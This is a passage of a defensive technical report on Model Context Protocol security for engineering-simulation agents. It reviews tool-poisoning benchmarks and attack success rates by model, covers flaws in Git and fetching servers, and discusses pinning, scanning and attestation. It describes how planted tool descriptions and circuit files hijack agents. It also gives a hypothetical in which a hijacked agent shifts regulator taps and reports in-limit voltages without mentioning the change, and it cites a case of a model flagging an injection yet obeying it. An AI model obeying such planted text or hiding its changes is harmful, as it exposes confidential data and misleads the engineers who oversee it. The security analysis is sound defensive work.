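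*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of poisoned tool descriptions. One language model drafted a description, a second tested whether it redirected the agent, and a third judged whether it looked malicious. The first model then revised the draft, for up to three rounds by default. On 548 MCPTox cases in which the poisoned tool was meant to stay unused, the attack success rate rose in all twelve model settings. The gain was small for DeepSeek-R1 (66.0% to 66.7%) and large for DeepSeek-V3 (44.8% to 78.4%).

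Their highest result, 84.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, should be read with caution. Li and colleagues report a 48.2% rate for that model with the original hand-written descriptions, but Wang and colleagues had reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same model and type of attack. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide, so the two set-ups must have differed in a way that affected this model. The two papers roughly agree on DeepSeek-V3's starting rate, so its rise is better evidence that automatic refinement helps an attacker.

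### Tests of applications and frameworks

A finished application adds its own instructions, approval dialogs and rules for duplicate names. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of attack, 15 times each, on three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor.

| Attack, with no added defence | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
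|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change after approval | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Misleading tool name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading server name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |

"Shadowing" usually means interference with another server's tool, but Shen and colleagues note that the literature uses both this term and "name collision" inconsistently. With only 15 runs per attack on each host, a 100% success rate shows that the chosen attack worked reliably on that version, but not how often other poisoned descriptions would work. Yang and colleagues also tried two add-on defences, and tool poisoning still succeeded every time except in one combination, where the success rate fell to 86.7%.

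In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven clients in November 2025. Their poisoned tools tried to read secret files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script. They graded the 28 combinations of client and attack by hand, rating 16 safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Cursor was unsafe on all four attacks. The coding assistant Cline was unsafe on the script attack, although the paper's text ranks it among the most secure clients.

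They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model behaved differently in different clients. Their list of versions undermines this conclusion. Cursor ran several models under its default setting, Langflow ran Claude Opus 4, and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Cursor's failures may come from the model, the client or both. The script test also provides little evidence about hidden text, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to.

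Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter in their approval dialogs, but a long value ran off the side of the window, as in the WhatsApp case. An engineer approving a simulation call might see the circuit name and miss what follows it.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, varied the model and the surrounding software separately by testing 18 models in each of 12 set-ups. The set-ups were eleven agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build agents) and OpenAI's plain programming interface. They ran each combination through 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs, on 22–24 July 2026. A legitimate server offered file and web tools, a malicious server ran beside it, and a separate web server recorded anything that reached the attacker's address.

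Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%). In 12.1% of those successes, the attacker's web server received the planted secret. In another 23.0%, it received a request without the secret, and in the remaining 64.9%, the agent sent a call that served the attack but produced no web request. Theft was thus confirmed in about 2.8% of the runs with a verdict. A real attacker would probably steal data more often, because half of the successful calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which only pretended to transmit data in the test.

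The model made far more difference than the framework:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A utility could run either Gemma or GPT-OSS on its own machines, but GPT-OSS's rate was about nine times Gemma's. Gemma's low rate is encouraging, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model did its normal work without an attack. The scenarios also come from published techniques, so recent models' training data may include similar ones. Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as an injection and then made the attacker's call anyway, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the model's own warnings.

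Nine of the twelve set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it refuses duplicate tool names, which 14 of the 45 scenarios used. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its executor rarely completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating this as a security feature. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code.

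### Why the success rates do not compare

Each test counts something different as a success:

| Test | What varied | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings | The model writes a harmful call to an honest tool | 36.5% on average |
| Li and colleagues | 12 model settings | The same, with refined descriptions | 7.4% to 84.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 hosts | The host breaks a security rule of the benchmark | 100% for tool poisoning |
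| Huang and colleagues | 7 clients | The testers grade the attack as unsafe | 5 of 28 combinations |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 12 set-ups and 18 models | The agent sends a harmful call, or a request reaches the attacker | 22.9% overall |

Results for Claude vary widely between tests. Yang and colleagues report 100% for tool poisoning in Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5. Huang and colleagues graded Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4.5 safe on three attacks and partial on the fourth. Shaikh and Montaruli measured 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5 across their frameworks. The tests differed in model version, application, attack text and definition of success, so nobody can say which of these caused the results to differ.

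Comparing models within one test is safer than comparing them across tests. Shaikh and Montaruli's table is a reasonable basis for preferring Opus 4.8 to Nova Pro, since both were tested on the same 45 scenarios. It does not give the probability that an attack through a poisoned simulator server would succeed against either model, and none of the five tests used an engineering simulator.

### The dispute over start-up commands

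A local server can do harm before it sends any description, because the host first has to start it. The host runs whatever command its configuration file contains, then waits for an MCP server to respond. If the command does something other than start a server, it will have done so before the host detects that no server is there.

On 15 April 2026, OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which called this a critical, systemic vulnerability at the core of MCP. Shaikh and Montaruli credit the company with identifying 14 catalogued flaws in MCP software, some of which let an attacker run code remotely through the stdio transport. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is intended and that starting a server requires the user's permission.

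Both sides describe the same mechanism but disagree about who should guard against its misuse. Anthropic's answer is sound when the user has read the command, since any program that launches other programs has to run the commands in its configuration. It is less convincing when the command came from elsewhere. For example, PowerMCP's installer writes the configuration itself. This is a convenience and not suspicious, but an engineer who runs the installer has agreed to install PowerMCP and may never see the individual commands. The same applies to a configuration file from a colleague or a tutorial.

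Shaikh and Montaruli received similar answers when they reported five problems to four organisations, all of which rejected the reports. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit said that the host should review tool calls. LangChain said that its library should pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that it already tells users in the AutoGen documentation to treat MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible for a single component, but together they leave the checking to whoever installs the server.

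### Community servers for costly simulators

In an engineering team, the person who approves a tool server is often a simulation specialist rather than a software security specialist. The team may have an expensive planning tool whose vendor offers no MCP server, or only an early one, and find a free community server advertised as able to connect the tool to an agent in an afternoon.

The server's provenance (who wrote it, who published it and whether anyone altered it in between) is worth checking first. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a package's name does not prove who uploaded it. An engineer who wants PowerMCP should start from the project's own repository, follow its link to the package, and compare the publisher's account with the project's maintainers. If they do not match, the package may still be an honest copy or an unrelated project with a similar name, but the engineer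 would be trusting someone other than PowerMCP's maintainers.

Installation instructions seldom encourage such checks. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 guides to installing MCP servers and report that 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Neither study reports how many servers for engineering software are malicious.

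### Pinning, scanning and internal registries

Pinning means recording what somebody reviewed and refusing anything else. The team pins the package by fixing its version number and cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes. The host pins the tools by storing a hash of each tool's description and schema, then checking them against the current versions each time it connects. In the WhatsApp case, this check would have exposed the new description before the model read it.

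The stored hashes must persist between sessions. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all the frameworks they tested request the tool list at most once per session, so a comparison within one session would never detect a change. Pinning does not catch a description that was poisoned from the start, or a remote server that changes its behavior but keeps the same description. Most simulator servers are still early releases that change quickly, so a team that pins one must review each release it adopts or go without the fixes.

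Scanners check tool descriptions for suspicious wording before they reach the model. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that flags instruction-like phrases, encoded text and long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios but missed attacks phrased as company policy, written in another language or delivered outside the description. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of which legitimately told the model to use a neighbouring tool. Simulator servers would probably trigger more false alarms of this kind, since their descriptions often have to tell the model to load a circuit before solving it.

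An attacker can also test a description against a scanner in advance. In Li and colleagues' o1-mini setting, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of the automatically refined ones. A stricter detector flagged 77.4% of the hand-written descriptions and 31.4% of the refined ones. Scanning takes little enough effort to be worth keeping, but a clean result is weak evidence that a server is safe.

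An internal registry puts these checks in one place. The company keeps its own copies of reviewed packages, with their approved descriptions and start-up commands, and configures its hosts to accept only those. Engineers no longer have to judge packages from unknown authors while working to a deadline. None of the five tests includes such a registry, so its benefits are inferred from how the attacks work. It would stop lookalike packages and unreviewed updates, but if a reviewer missed a poisoned description, the registry would distribute it to every workstation.

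Two smaller measures need no registry. The host can refuse duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI already does, and the engineer can run the simulation server without unrelated servers connected. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks through one compromised server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five. Their attacks did not use tool descriptions, but they relied on the same shared context. In the interconnection study, the engineer would lose very little by removing the unit converter.

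### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to the protocol itself, called AttestMCP. Each server holds a certificate, signed by a recognised authority, that states what kinds of function the server may offer. Every message includes a code that proves which server sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. The host labels text that a server submits to the model and asks the user before data from one server goes to another. The extension adds about 8 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

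AttestMCP reportedly reduced attack success from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The hostile text was in resources, tool results and requests from a server to the model, but not in tool descriptions, so the 12.4% does not measure protection against tool poisoning.

It is also unclear how much achieving this reduction would limit the agent's work in practice. In a separate comparison, asking the user before each transfer between servers lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 31.7% and the agent's task completion rate from 94.2% to 87.4%. Blocking all such transfers lowered attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. Maloyan and Namiot describe asking the user as AttestMCP's default, yet elsewhere they credit AttestMCP with the 8.7%. If the headline result depends on blocking all transfers, the agent would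 complete about a third fewer tasks than it otherwise could.

The certificates would help most in showing who published a server. For an open-source server, the authority would verify the maintainer's identity and link the certificate to the maintainer's account on a package index, so an engineer could tell the project's own release from a lookalike. The authority would not read the tool descriptions, so a maintainer with a valid certificate, or an attacker who had taken over the maintainer's account, could still publish a poisoned description until the authority revoked the certificate.

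## Tools with more power than the task needs

A certificate or registry can establish who published a server, but a legitimate server may still offer tools that do far more than a study requires. The extra power does no harm as long as the agent follows the engineer's instructions. If hidden text redirects the agent, which security researchers call hijacking, the attacker can use every tool the agent has.

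### Any code, or a fixed list of operations

MATLAB's server and Grid-Orch have opposite designs. MathWorks' *MATLAB MCP Core Server* lists five tools. One reports which MATLAB products the computer has, and one checks a script for likely errors without running it. The other three run code from a script file, a file of tests, or text that the model sends directly. The schema for this last tool requires only that the code be a string of text, so it doesn't exclude any program.

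These broad tools are very useful to engineers because the model can write an analysis itself, so nobody has to build a tool for each kind. *MathWorks launches open-source tools for MATLAB AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) describes agents that write MATLAB code, run it in a live session, inspect the output or errors, and repeat until they reach a result. In *Experiments with Claude code and MATLAB MCP Core Server*, a MATLAB user disabled the line that defined gravity in a small ballistics simulation, and Claude repaired the script when asked. Claude could also create MATLAB notebooks from scratch after the user showed it samples of the format.

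An attacker who hijacks the agent can do almost anything the engineer's account can do, because MATLAB code can read and write files, open web addresses and pass commands to the operating system. The server has a setting for the folder in which MATLAB starts, by default the engineer's home or Documents folder, but this setting doesn't prevent MATLAB code from opening files elsewhere.

The same user found this problem after connecting two servers on a Mac, a file server restricted to one folder inside Documents and the MATLAB server. According to Claude, it could not directly open files outside that folder. But MATLAB ran with the user's system privileges, and the user reports having shown that Claude could run system-level commands through the code-evaluation tool. The folder restriction worked but applied only to the file server. This is a single user's report and doesn't list the commands,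 though it fits MathWorks' description of the tool.

According to the post, after Claude repaired the script, the MATLAB window kept showing the old version until the user reloaded the file. An engineer who keeps MATLAB open to watch the agent could therefore miss a change to a script.

MathWorks advises users to review every tool call before it runs. For the code-evaluation tool, this means reading a program each time. Paul describes the model as both generating the code and deciding to run it, so the engineer's approval is the main check between writing the code and running it. The MathWorks licence allows the server to be used only with a MATLAB installation for personal automation, not with a central one, so the server would most naturally run on the engineer's own workstation, which also holds the engineer's other files.

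Grid-Orch limits the engineer to its 36 typed tools. If no tool covers an analysis, such as a fault-current study, the engineer has to wait for a developer to write one. Liu and colleagues also expect that the model may choose the right tool less reliably as the list grows and the descriptions start to overlap. A hijacked agent can misuse the tools but cannot write new ones, so it can't open the engineer's email, for example, unless one of the existing tools can be made to do it.

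A company that uses MATLAB can also choose the narrower design. With MathWorks' *MCP Framework for MATLAB Production Server* (2026), a utility could let an agent run a voltage check without giving it access to all of MATLAB. The utility would have to write the voltage-check function and decide which parameters it accepts, which is probably why the general server is easier to adopt.

### Simulation files that run code

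Even a typed tool that only loads a circuit can end up running code. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) develops OpenDSS, and its *Basics of the OpenDSS Scripting Language* explains that text scripts, including circuit files, can control every function of the program. According to EPRI's command list, *Executive*, OpenDSS processes a file's contents as if someone had typed them at its command line. Most commands in a circuit file define lines, loads and transformers, but the language also has commands that pass text to the Windows command prompt, open a network connection to another program, change the working folder, and save a circuit over existing files.

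In the interconnection study, the agent calls the loading tool with one parameter, the path of the developer's file. The path has the right type and points to an approved folder, so the server accepts the call. OpenDSS then executes whatever the developer wrote. The attack works even if the language model resists every prompt injection, because the engineer asked it to load the file.

What such a file can do depends on the version of the solver. Grid-Orch runs OpenDSS through a Python package from DSS-Extensions, a separate project that maintains its own version of the engine. In DSS-Extensions' *Main API (module DSS)*, the operating-system command is off by default, and trying to use it produces an error. Changing the working folder is allowed by default, at least in the older versions that the documentation covers. A hostile circuit therefore probably couldn't reach the operating system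 through this command in Grid-Orch, but it might on a server that uses EPRI's own Windows program.

Compiled components are harder for a reviewer to inspect than commands in a text file. EPRI's documentation says that a generator's definition can name a compiled library written by somebody else. OpenDSS loads the library and calls its functions to calculate how the generator behaves. CIMHub's *Slot* lists other elements that can do the same, including batteries, wind generators and solar plants like the one in the developer's file. OpenDSS checks that the library contains the functions it expects, but not what else those functions do. EPRI also states that OpenDSS looks for the library in the current folder, and loading a circuit can make the circuit's own folder the current one. OpenDSS would then find a library that arrived in the same package as the circuit file.

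The library can also call functions inside OpenDSS. EPRI's *OpenDSS CallBack Routines* lists one that adds an action to the solver's control queue. A component meant to represent one inverter can therefore affect the rest of the simulation. It also runs with the solver's permissions on the computer.

Utilities can't simply refuse all compiled components. Manufacturers prefer them because they hide the design of a product's controls, and some contain the same code as the real controller, which makes the simulation more accurate. IEEE and CIGRE, two engineering bodies, have defined a common format so that one compiled component can work in several simulators. *DLL programming in EMTP* (Mahseredjian, 2020) documents a comparable feature in EMTP, a simulator of fast electrical transients. Users can attach a compiled module to a device symbol and keep it in a library like any other component,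 so an engineer who places the device on a diagram may not realise that it contains somebody else's program.

In MATLAB, if a supplier sends a model file with its own tests and the engineer asks the agent to run them, the test tool executes the supplier's code.

All of this was possible before language models, because an engineer who opens a hostile circuit by hand runs the same commands. An engineer using an agent, though, may never see that a library is in the same folder as the circuit, and text in one file can cause the agent to load another. Neither the schema nor the model's training will reliably prevent the code from running, but a sandbox can limit what it does.

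### Flaws in the Git server

Typed tools also depend on the server's code enforcing its stated limits. Git records successive versions of files in a folder called a repository, and engineers use it for scripts and model files as well as software. Anthropic's official MCP server for Git has a setting that is supposed to restrict it to one repository. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws the company found in the server in 2025. Cyata sells security software for agents, so it benefits from such findings, but Anthropic accepted the report and fixed the flaws.

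The simplest flaw was that the server never compared the path in a call with the repository in its settings, so a call could name any repository on the computer. The tool for creating a repository had no path check either, so an agent could turn a private folder into a repository and then use the other tools to read the folder's files into the model's context. The last flaw was in the tool that compares versions, which passed a parameter to Git unchecked. Git could interpret the value as an option instead of a version name, and one such option writes the output to a file, overwriting its contents.

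In every case the parameters had the correct type, so schema validation would have accepted them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) explains that, for the comparison tool, the server now rejects values that start with a hyphen and confirms that the value names something that exists in the repository. Anthropic removed the tool that created repositories because the server was only meant to work with existing ones, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025).

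The flaws became more serious when the user had also connected Anthropic's file server. Neither server had a tool for running programs. But Git can run a program on each file it records if the repository's settings name one, and the file server could write those settings. The hijacked agent would create a repository, use the file server to change its settings, and ask the Git server to record a file. Git would then run the attacker's program with the user's permissions.

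Severity scores don't capture this combination, because each score describes one flaw in one server. On version 4 of the standard scale, INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates two of the flaws as medium, and The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) lists the third at 6.3 out of 10, also medium. The news site Techzine recommends evaluating an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool. That is good advice here, but it requires somebody to know what every connected server can do.

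The fixes took almost six months. Cyata first reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic classed the report as merely informative the next day. Anthropic reopened the case after Cyata sent a second report with more serious consequences, and the last fixes came in December. Version 2025.12.18 and later include all of them. Cyata showed what a hijacked agent could do with these tools but did not show how often a model would follow the hidden instructions, and its work did not involve simulation software.

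*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by the security company Snyk, had already shown a similar weakness in a community server that operates Amazon's cloud through a command-line program. The server checked that each command began with the permitted program's name, but a second command could follow the first. Snyk hid an instruction in a code file telling the model to add a second command to its later calls. The approval dialog began with the operation the user had asked for, so the call looked harmless at a glance. The attack worked only when the user had explicitly referred the model to that file. The attack also shows that a local server can be exposed without a network connection, because the attacker's text can reach it through the model.

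### Requests to internal addresses

Some tools accept a web address and fetch whatever is there. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, an attacker outside the organisation can make it send requests to computers inside the network, which is called server-side request forgery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, says that five organisations have repaired such flaws after the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported them: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

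Google's flaw was in a server that connects agents to databases and other data sources. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the server cleaned the parameters it received, but its web client followed redirects (instructions from one address to go to another) without restriction. A request could therefore pass the first check and still reach an internal address. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a malicious prompt could supply the necessary parameter, so the attacker wouldn't need direct access to the server. Google now checks the IP address against lists of allowed and blocked ranges.

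This was the second such problem in the same server within weeks. Secure ISS's *Google MCP Toolbox Critical Path Traversal Vulnerability* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10, that let callers get outside the part of a website the operator had restricted them to. Version 1.3.0 fixed that flaw but still had the request-forgery flaw, which affected every version from 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.

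Mohiuddin says that one of the two fetching tools in JPMorgan's server checked each address against a list of approved domains, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the weakness came from a feature JPMorgan added.

Mohiuddin argues that the flaw is structural, because teams with no shared code keep making the same mistake. Five cases make this plausible, but he was looking for this particular flaw, so they don't indicate how common it is. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* (2026) reports an automated review of about 300 official servers that found vulnerabilities in three, all of them connected to databases. The vulnerabilities included unchecked database queries and missing authentication, but not request forgery. An automated review can miss flaws, so three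 in 300 is not a reliable rate either.

Sources disagree about what to call the problem. Mohiuddin calls an attack "protocol pivoting" when an instruction enters through one system and exploits the trust another system places in it. According to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. The distinction makes little practical difference to a utility, since a hostile address can reach the server through injection, and the server then uses it because the check is missing.

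Simulation servers can have the same kind of parameter. RTE's pypowsybl-mcp, for example, can load a power network from a web address. Nobody has reported a flaw in it, but any tool of this type needs to check the destination, including after redirects. On a utility's computer network, such a tool might be able to reach licence servers, measurement databases and the library of feeder models.

### The confused deputy

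These attacks share a structure that computer scientists call the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that holds rights and uses them on behalf of others. It is confused when an attacker who lacks those rights gets it to use them for the attacker's purposes. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into an account, because the deputy already has access.

In the interconnection study, the developer cannot open the feeder model, but the simulation server can. If a comment in the developer's file leads the agent to export the model, the server's permission check will pass because the engineer is allowed to export it. The server cannot detect that the developer's comment prompted the export, because an MCP tool call doesn't record which text in the context led to it.

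Developers, rather than the protocol, determine how much power the deputy has. According to Akamai, they decide how a server authenticates its callers, how it stores credentials, and what privileges it has on the system behind it. A developer who wants the server to work for everyone has a reason to give it a broad account, and every caller can then benefit from that account's rights. Narrower access tokens reduce what a confused deputy can do, but they can't eliminate the problem because the study itself requires access to the confidential feeder.

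### How far the capability firewall holds

The name "capability firewall" fits Grid-Orch's published design in one respect, because no tool accepts code from the model. But a hijacked agent can still do harm with calls that are individually valid.

Suppose the solar plant raises the voltage at its bus to 1.07 per unit, above the limit of 1.05. The hijacked agent moves an upstream regulator down four taps, and since each tap on a standard regulator changes the voltage by about 0.00625 per unit, the voltage falls to roughly 1.045. The agent solves the circuit again and truthfully reports that all the listed voltages are within limits, but doesn't mention that it changed the feeder's settings. The tap positions are well within the permitted range of −16 to +16, so a schema check would not reject them.

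Blocking this sequence everywhere would not help either, because engineers need it. Grid-Orch's procedure for correcting high voltage starts by adjusting taps, then adds reactors and removes excess capacitors. Whether the changes are legitimate depends on what the engineer asked for, and a schema doesn't contain that information. Grid-Orch displays each tool's name, arguments and raw output in a collapsible panel above the answer, but this protects only engineers who open it.

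Leaving out the tools that a task doesn't need would be more effective. Nine of Grid-Orch's 36 tools change capacitors, reactors or regulators, and a basic voltage check on a new plant requires none of them. The check does require a way to add the plant, which the published list of tool categories doesn't mention. The demonstration added a 2-megawatt plant, so one of the tools can presumably do more than its summary suggests. Anyone restricting a server needs to know what each tool can change, and a short description may not be enough.

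File paths need their own check. The schema can confirm that a path is text, but a path can start in an approved folder and then lead out of it. A symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere, can have the same effect. Grid-Orch has the check that Anthropic's Git server lacked. It works out where a path leads, accepts it only if the destination is in an approved folder, and blocks symbolic links.

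The server checks only the path in the tool call, but a circuit file can name other files. OpenDSS circuits commonly have a main file that loads others, along with tables of coordinates and load profiles. The solver opens these itself after the server has approved the main file. To cover them, the server would also have to check the file names inside the circuit, or run the solver where it can reach only permitted files.

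The Git case suggests another way around a typed loader, though no published test appears to have tried it on a simulator. If the engineer's desktop application also has a file server that can write to the approved directory, a hijacked agent could write its own circuit script there and ask the simulation server to load it. Both calls would be valid, so the loader would run commands written by the model, which the capability firewall is meant to prevent. The published tool list for Grid-Orch's own web application includes no general file-writing tool, so the danger arises mainly when someone connects a similar server to a desktop application that has one.

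### What the interconnection study needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the rights its task requires. The table compares those rights with the ones an agent gets when an engineer installs a local server with a code-running tool, such as MATLAB's, using the default settings. The right-hand column follows from the server's documented design and the ordinary rights of a user account. An agent would get fewer rights at a company that already restricts its workstations.

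| Right | What the study needs | What a default installation grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The developer's circuit file and one feeder model | Every file the engineer can open, including other feeders and stored passwords |
| Writing files | A working copy of the feeder and the report | Every file the engineer can change, including the original feeder model |
| Running programs | The solver | Any program the engineer can start |
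| Commands in the developer's file | Definitions of the plant's elements | Whatever the solver's language and version allow |
| Compiled components | None for a steady-state voltage check, unless the plant's definition depends on one | Any library the solver can load |
| Changing the circuit | Adding the plant to the working copy | Any change, including regulator taps and capacitors |
| Network access for the simulation server | None, or only a licence server | Every address the workstation can reach, including internal ones |
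| Duration | One study | As long as the server stays connected |

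## How models, results and operational data leak

The agent in the interconnection study can read the confidential feeder model even with the narrowest rights. That data can leak without an attacker, because in normal use the host sends model files and results to a language-model provider, and copies remain in chat histories, logs and shared server sessions. An attacker can also steal the data by injecting an instruction that makes the agent send it out through a tool it already has.

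### What simulation data gives away

Anyone who has the feeder model can run the same studies as the utility. An attacker could remove one line at a time to see which loss leaves the most customers without power, or look for the regulator setting that pushes voltages furthest outside the limits. These trials would not affect the real network, so the utility would have no way to notice them.

In product design, the solver's input file contains the shape of the part, its materials and the loads it must withstand. A competitor with the input file for a stent could copy the device and see how close it comes to failing.

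Simulation results can reveal the model's inputs even when the model itself is kept private. Suppose a results table lists voltages of 1.00 and 0.99 per unit at the two ends of a line on the 12.47-kilovolt feeder. The voltage from each phase to neutral is about 7,200 volts, so the line drops 72 volts. An outsider who knows the cable's type and length can work out its resistance. If that is 0.6 ohms, the current is 72 / 0.6 = 120 amperes, and the load beyond the line is about 0.86 megawatts per phase. (This treats the line and the load as purely resistive, while a real calculation also needs the phase angles.) If a single factory is at the end of the line, the outsider knows its consumption, and a simulation of a whole day might show when its shifts start.

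### Legal restrictions

Companies that run North America's bulk power system (high-voltage transmission and large power stations) must follow the critical infrastructure protection standards (NERC CIP) set by NERC, the region's reliability organisation. Among other things, these standards require them to protect information that an attacker could use against the control computers. Liu and colleagues cite the standards as a reason to offer language models that run inside the utility. The standards would often not cover the feeder in the interconnection study, because local distribution is generally outside the bulk system, though contracts or state law may still require confidentiality. The US energy regulator, FERC, separately protects detailed engineering information about energy infrastructure that would help someone plan an attack.

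Product design data can be subject to export controls. The US rules for military goods (ITAR) and for goods with both civil and military uses (EAR) cover technical data as well as hardware. Disclosing controlled data to a foreign national can count as an export under both sets of rules, even inside the United States. An engineer who gives an agent a controlled turbine model therefore needs to know where the provider's servers are and which of the provider's staff could read the data.

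Choosing a storage region affects only where data is located. OpenAI lets customers of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, store data in any of ten regions. In the United States and Europe, it also runs the models within the chosen region, and it does the same for a few models in the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven regions, it may process data elsewhere.

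### Copies that remain after normal use

The host resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the six tool calls in the interconnection study lead to seven requests to the provider. The last five requests contain the feeder summary, and a provider that keeps requests for 30 days would hold five copies of it from one short study.

The terms depend on the product as well as the provider. The table gives those in force in November 2026, mainly from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation. The row on personal accounts comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

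| Service | What the provider keeps by default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, most models | No conversation content | Up to two years if automated safety systems flag it |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and outputs for 30 days | The same, and zero retention only with Anthropic's express authorisation |
| Personal Claude accounts | Deleted chats for up to 30 days in back-end storage | – |
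| Local Claude Code and Cowork sessions available through Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts for six years | The organisation can set another period |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and in one common interface the responses for at least 30 days | Zero retention for customers OpenAI approves |

Anthropic's pages differ on the first row. *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes deletion within 30 days for API customers, whereas the technical documentation describes no retention by default. A utility should rely on its contract rather than either page.

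The 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos models began on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled cases, such as when the safety systems flag it. A log records every access.

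In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI, by contrast, commits to keeping zero retention for its most capable models and to looking for misuse with automated checks on storage that the customer controls. Its developer terms still let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers after written notice. A utility that needs zero retention from Anthropic can still avoid models that are easy to deceive, because the rule does not cover Opus 5, which had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's published comparison.

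Zero retention also has gaps. Anthropic does not offer it for the Team and Enterprise versions of its chat applications, so an engineer who runs the study in Claude Desktop would not have it. Zero retention also excludes the MCP connector, which lets Anthropic's servers call a remote MCP server. If a zero-retention customer uses the connector, the API returns no error, and Anthropic's standard retention policy applies to that data. A local server over stdio does not use the connector. According to OpenAI, data sent to a remote MCP server falls under the retention policy of whoever runs that server.

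A developer might make a tool safer by listing the permitted bus names in its schema, but some providers' data protections don't fully cover schemas. If the tool uses Anthropic's strict checking, Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under zero retention. OpenAI excludes schemas for structured output from its promise of regional storage. A real feeder's bus names are therefore better kept in the server's own checks.

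Simulation software can also send data to its vendor. MathWorks collects usage data from the MATLAB server by default, though a start-up setting turns this off. MathWorks describes the data as fully anonymized. Collecting it reveals much less than the conversation itself would, but a company with strict rules on outgoing data will want to know about it.

The utility also makes its own copies. Grid-Orch saves chat sessions and circuit metadata in a database and circuit files in a separate store. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. With the hash, the utility can later prove which result the agent received without storing the confidential result again. The parameters may also be confidential, so the log needs the same protection as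 the feeder model.

Colleagues who share a server may see each other's data. Each Grid-Orch server process has one OpenDSS engine, and requests from different sessions queue for it. The queue prevents two calculations from running at once but does not by itself separate the sessions' circuits. Unless the server reloads the right circuit whenever it switches sessions, an engineer who asks for bus voltages could receive those of a colleague's feeder. Liu and colleagues suggest running several containers, each with its own engine, so that users can simulate in parallel. Giving each user a container would also keep their data separate.

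### The three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Willison argues that MCP makes it easy to combine these conditions by accident, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources and a single tool often meets more than one condition.

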